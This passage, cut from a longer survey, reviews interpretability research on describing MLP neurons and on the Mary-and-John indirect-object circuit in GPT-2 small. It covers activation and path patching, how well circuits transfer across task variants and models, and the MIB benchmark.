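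Interpreting a neuron from one corpus could still be a problem for MLP neurons, so it matters how researchers tested their descriptions of these neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text.

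That is an easy comparison. A description of neuron 221 as a detector of questions about songs would score very well if tested on the neuron's top Quora questions mixed with random text, but it would still be wrong about Wikipedia and novels. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions also passed a harder test, in which new passages written from them activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, but not that they cover everything that does.

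Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, addressed the 2021 result more directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* lists changing explanations across datasets among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's hidden state as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely in two questions that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

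An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so changing the corpus can change only the size and sign of what it adds. This is a good answer to the 2021 objection, and it extends the approach of Neo and colleagues to neurons without an obvious next word. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers still need varied text to learn when a neuron will be active, because they can't work that out from what it adds.

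In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) also criticises the choice of data, arguing that the field set out to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If so, high scores on ordinary text may be weak evidence about the cases that matter most. The choice of model also affects the results. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the model they tested raised its prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total.

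Detecting harmful text is a more practical test because the labels don't come from the neuron's own top examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what activates them and used these neurons as detectors without further training. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

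## Circuits in language models and the prompts used to find them

Researchers looking for circuits in language models mostly write their own short prompts instead of using an existing dataset like the Penn Treebank. Even so, one set of prompts from 2022 has become a standard test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

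In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They designed their prompts to suit the analysis, whereas MNIST, ImageNet and the Penn Treebank existed before the methods that researchers tried on them. Other researchers then reused the prompts.

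### Activation patching

Before GPT-2 picks a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Activation patching tests whether a given head contributes to the logit difference:

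1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on an altered prompt without the needed information, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and record the head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output with the one from step 2.
4. Record the new logit difference, and average the change over many prompts.

Suppose the difference starts at 3.5. If it falls to 2.0, the head was helping the model choose "Mary". If it rises to 4.5, the head was working against the right answer. If it stays the same, either the head doesn't matter for this task or another head makes up for its loss.

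A head can affect the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these effects. It replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input.

### The circuit for Mary and John

The search produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

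| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
| S-inhibition heads | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
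| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are removed |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the attention heads outside it with its average over three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left all the MLP layers in place, and the model could not do the task without those after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains only attention's contribution.

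When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because backup heads took over. Patching one head at a time can miss these backups.

A circuit can also match the model's score and still be incomplete. A smaller version of the circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared their scores. The scores still matched when the heads were chosen at random or by group, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the intact model's logit difference.

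### Why templates suit patching

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies GPT-2 small's mistakes on this task, chosen because it "has the right shape". The answer is a single word, so success is easy to score. The templates vary only in known ways, and earlier studies provide results for comparison.

Patching also works best when the two prompts line up word by word. If the ninth word of the original is the second "John", the altered prompt needs a name there too. Otherwise the replacement would carry information about a different part of the sentence. For this reason, Wang and colleagues calculated averages separately for each of their 15 templates.

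The altered prompt partly determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping a random name into the prompt tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one, which is a different task from choosing "Mary" over "John".

The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but its accuracy was 92% when Mueller and colleagues let it answer with any word. Comparing only the two names leaves few errors to study. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which examines whether circuits explain a model's mistakes, found 640 errors in 60,000 prompts.

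This design suits questions with one short answer. It is much harder to apply to a summary or a piece of advice, which could begin with many different words.

### Changing the sentence

If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

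The prediction was right, but the simple rule can't be the whole explanation. It would drop both names and leave no answer, yet the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on its own on variants with both names repeated and found that it did better than the full model. This shows that the heads are useful beyond the original template, but also that the circuit no longer matched the model it was supposed to explain.

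The circuit can fail on the original kind of prompt too. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differed most, and found differences far larger than average. Some of the failures involved romantic contexts, which the usual templates can easily produce because their eight objects include "ring", "necklace" and "kiss" (listed in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026).

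*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare prompts beginning "When Mary and John" with prompts beginning "When John and Mary". The features largely matched the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but the model used subtly different circuits for the two name orders, which earlier work had not distinguished. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families that depended on the template.

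### Trying a circuit on other versions of its task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the broadest test of such changes in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity binding prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the" for the model to complete. They made 32 variants by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter. For example, some prompts named three people instead of two, or used single letters instead of names.

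For each variant they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and measured its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully patched model. Each circuit was then tested on the other variants of its task. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling error could explain.

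| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer was less common than average in the Mary-and-John task, where only 3 of the 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

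One-way transfer is hard to interpret because the two variants might use different mechanisms that overlap, or one might need everything the other needs and a little more. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

They also showed that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can combine more than one mechanism. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed data could easily have reported this circuit as a single mechanism.

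Their remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each prompt, then find a circuit for each group. In the seven clearest pairs, this grouping mostly separated the two variants, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits divided cleanly between the variants. In the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Different circuits for the same computation

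Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing only how common the words were. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is "D". The researchers used four word-frequency bands and a control that mixed them, with three repeats per model in each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

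The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, most of this variation came from repeating the search, since two circuits from the same band had on average only 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

The circuits differed much less in performance. Depending on the model, they were on average only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on their own condition than on the others. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also moved the hidden state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time.

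Transfer between bands was uneven in the largest model, where circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the gap. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the gap was reversed in most of the models. Circuits for that task also transferred broadly between bands.

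A method that never detects separate mechanisms would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained to use two mechanisms. The first word of each prompt determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the two rules shared about 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits found in repeated searches on one rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

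The two 2026 studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, whereas finding the eighth item in a list may take different steps from finding the first. Rai and colleagues also found two-way transfer in all nine pairs on repeated sequences, nearly the same copying task. Their results support Bayat Makou and colleagues' warning against comparing circuits by their connections alone, since the typical overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

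Treating a circuit as specific to one task may also be wrong. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were highly consistent within a task, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent.

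### What it would mean for a mechanism to generalise

A finding could fail to carry over to other models as well as to other prompts. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so finding that head 3 does something in one model gives no reason to expect it of head 3 in another. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

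- **Function:** they do the same thing.
- **Development:** they appear at the same stage of training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relation:** they connect to other parts in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott argues that only the first is strictly necessary, but that the others give more confidence that two circuits are alike. Trott ran a test on heads that attend to the previous word, a simple kind that also appears in the Mary-and-John circuit. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, each trained nine times from different random starting weights and examined at 16 points during training.

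In all four sizes, strong previous-word attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The layer in which it emerged varied considerably, even between copies of the same model. Findings from one model about when these heads develop would therefore generalise to the rest of this family, but findings about their location often would not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The models also shared their training data, so the timing may differ in models trained on other text.

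Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a related argument in *Position*, a 2026 paper on causality in interpretability that distinguishes three levels of evidence. An association shows that an activation correlates with a behaviour. An intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour. A counterfactual describes what the model would have done on a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

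Activation patching shows that a set of heads can change the output on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that this is the only set that can, or that the effect will persist on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and under what conditions the result should transfer.

One study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could suggest more than the method had shown. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate of any type, at 64%.

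These figures are rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and seven models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately. The scheme also counted "the circuit" as a claim that only one circuit exists, although authors may just mean the one they found. Leaving out cases that rest on such conventions lowers the overall rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figures describe wording and don't show that the findings are wrong.

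### The new standard tests

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because existing comparisons of methods were hard to reconcile. One part ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for locating a particular piece of information inside a model, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Both parts have public leaderboards, which interpretability researchers seldom had when they used MNIST or ImageNet.

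Mueller and colleagues picked two of MIB's four tasks, the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic, because researchers had studied them extensively. They added simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions to cover tasks that had not been studied extensively, and warned that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They also added larger models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B.

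For circuits, one of the two main scores measures how far faithfulness stays from 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections, and 0 is the best possible score. Some results on the Mary-and-John task show why one model is not enough:

| How the method ranks connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
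|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| By patching each one separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| By estimating the effect of patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Patching each connection was the best method on GPT-2 small and one of the weaker ones on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest patching may have done worse on Qwen partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. But a researcher who tested the methods only on GPT-2 small would have had no reason to suspect that patching could do worse on another model.

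The benchmark only partly reduces the field's earlier concentration on one model and one task. GPT-2 small, the most familiar small model, scores 92% on the Mary-and-John task and 10% or less on all the others, so researchers who keep using it are largely limited to that task, which is also the most familiar. The private test set guards against overfitting by using names and objects that are missing from the public data, but Rai and colleagues' results suggest that new sentence structures would be a harder test.

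Researchers have used MIB for a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two of the most effective ways to find circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

The published circuit is now a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that a system may remember it instead of rediscovering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads when asked about the circuit, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the team worked.

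### The defence of small test cases

Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study closely to learn about others. The backup heads are a good example. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later studies that found similar compensation when researchers removed important heads, and parallel routes to the same answer in the much larger Llama-2 7B. They also cite evidence of consistent Mary-and-John circuits across several sizes of Pythia. Wang and colleagues' own brief look at GPT-2 medium was less encouraging, since some heads that directly affected its output attended to neither name.

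Simple tasks also make it easier to find the cause of a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues could change how frequent the words were without changing the task, which would be difficult with ordinary prose. Trott defends choosing previous-word heads on similar grounds, arguing that if researchers can't establish that a mechanism generalises in such a simple case, they have little hope of doing so in complicated ones.

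A small test case can even come with a known circuit to check methods against, which ImageNet and the Treebank don't provide. MIB includes a model that researchers trained to do the Mary-and-John task using a circuit they specified in advance. They could then calculate how often a method ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Patching each connection separately did so 28% of the time, worse than a random ranking, while the version with integrated gradients did so 71% of the time. On GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit, the two methods had looked almost equally good.
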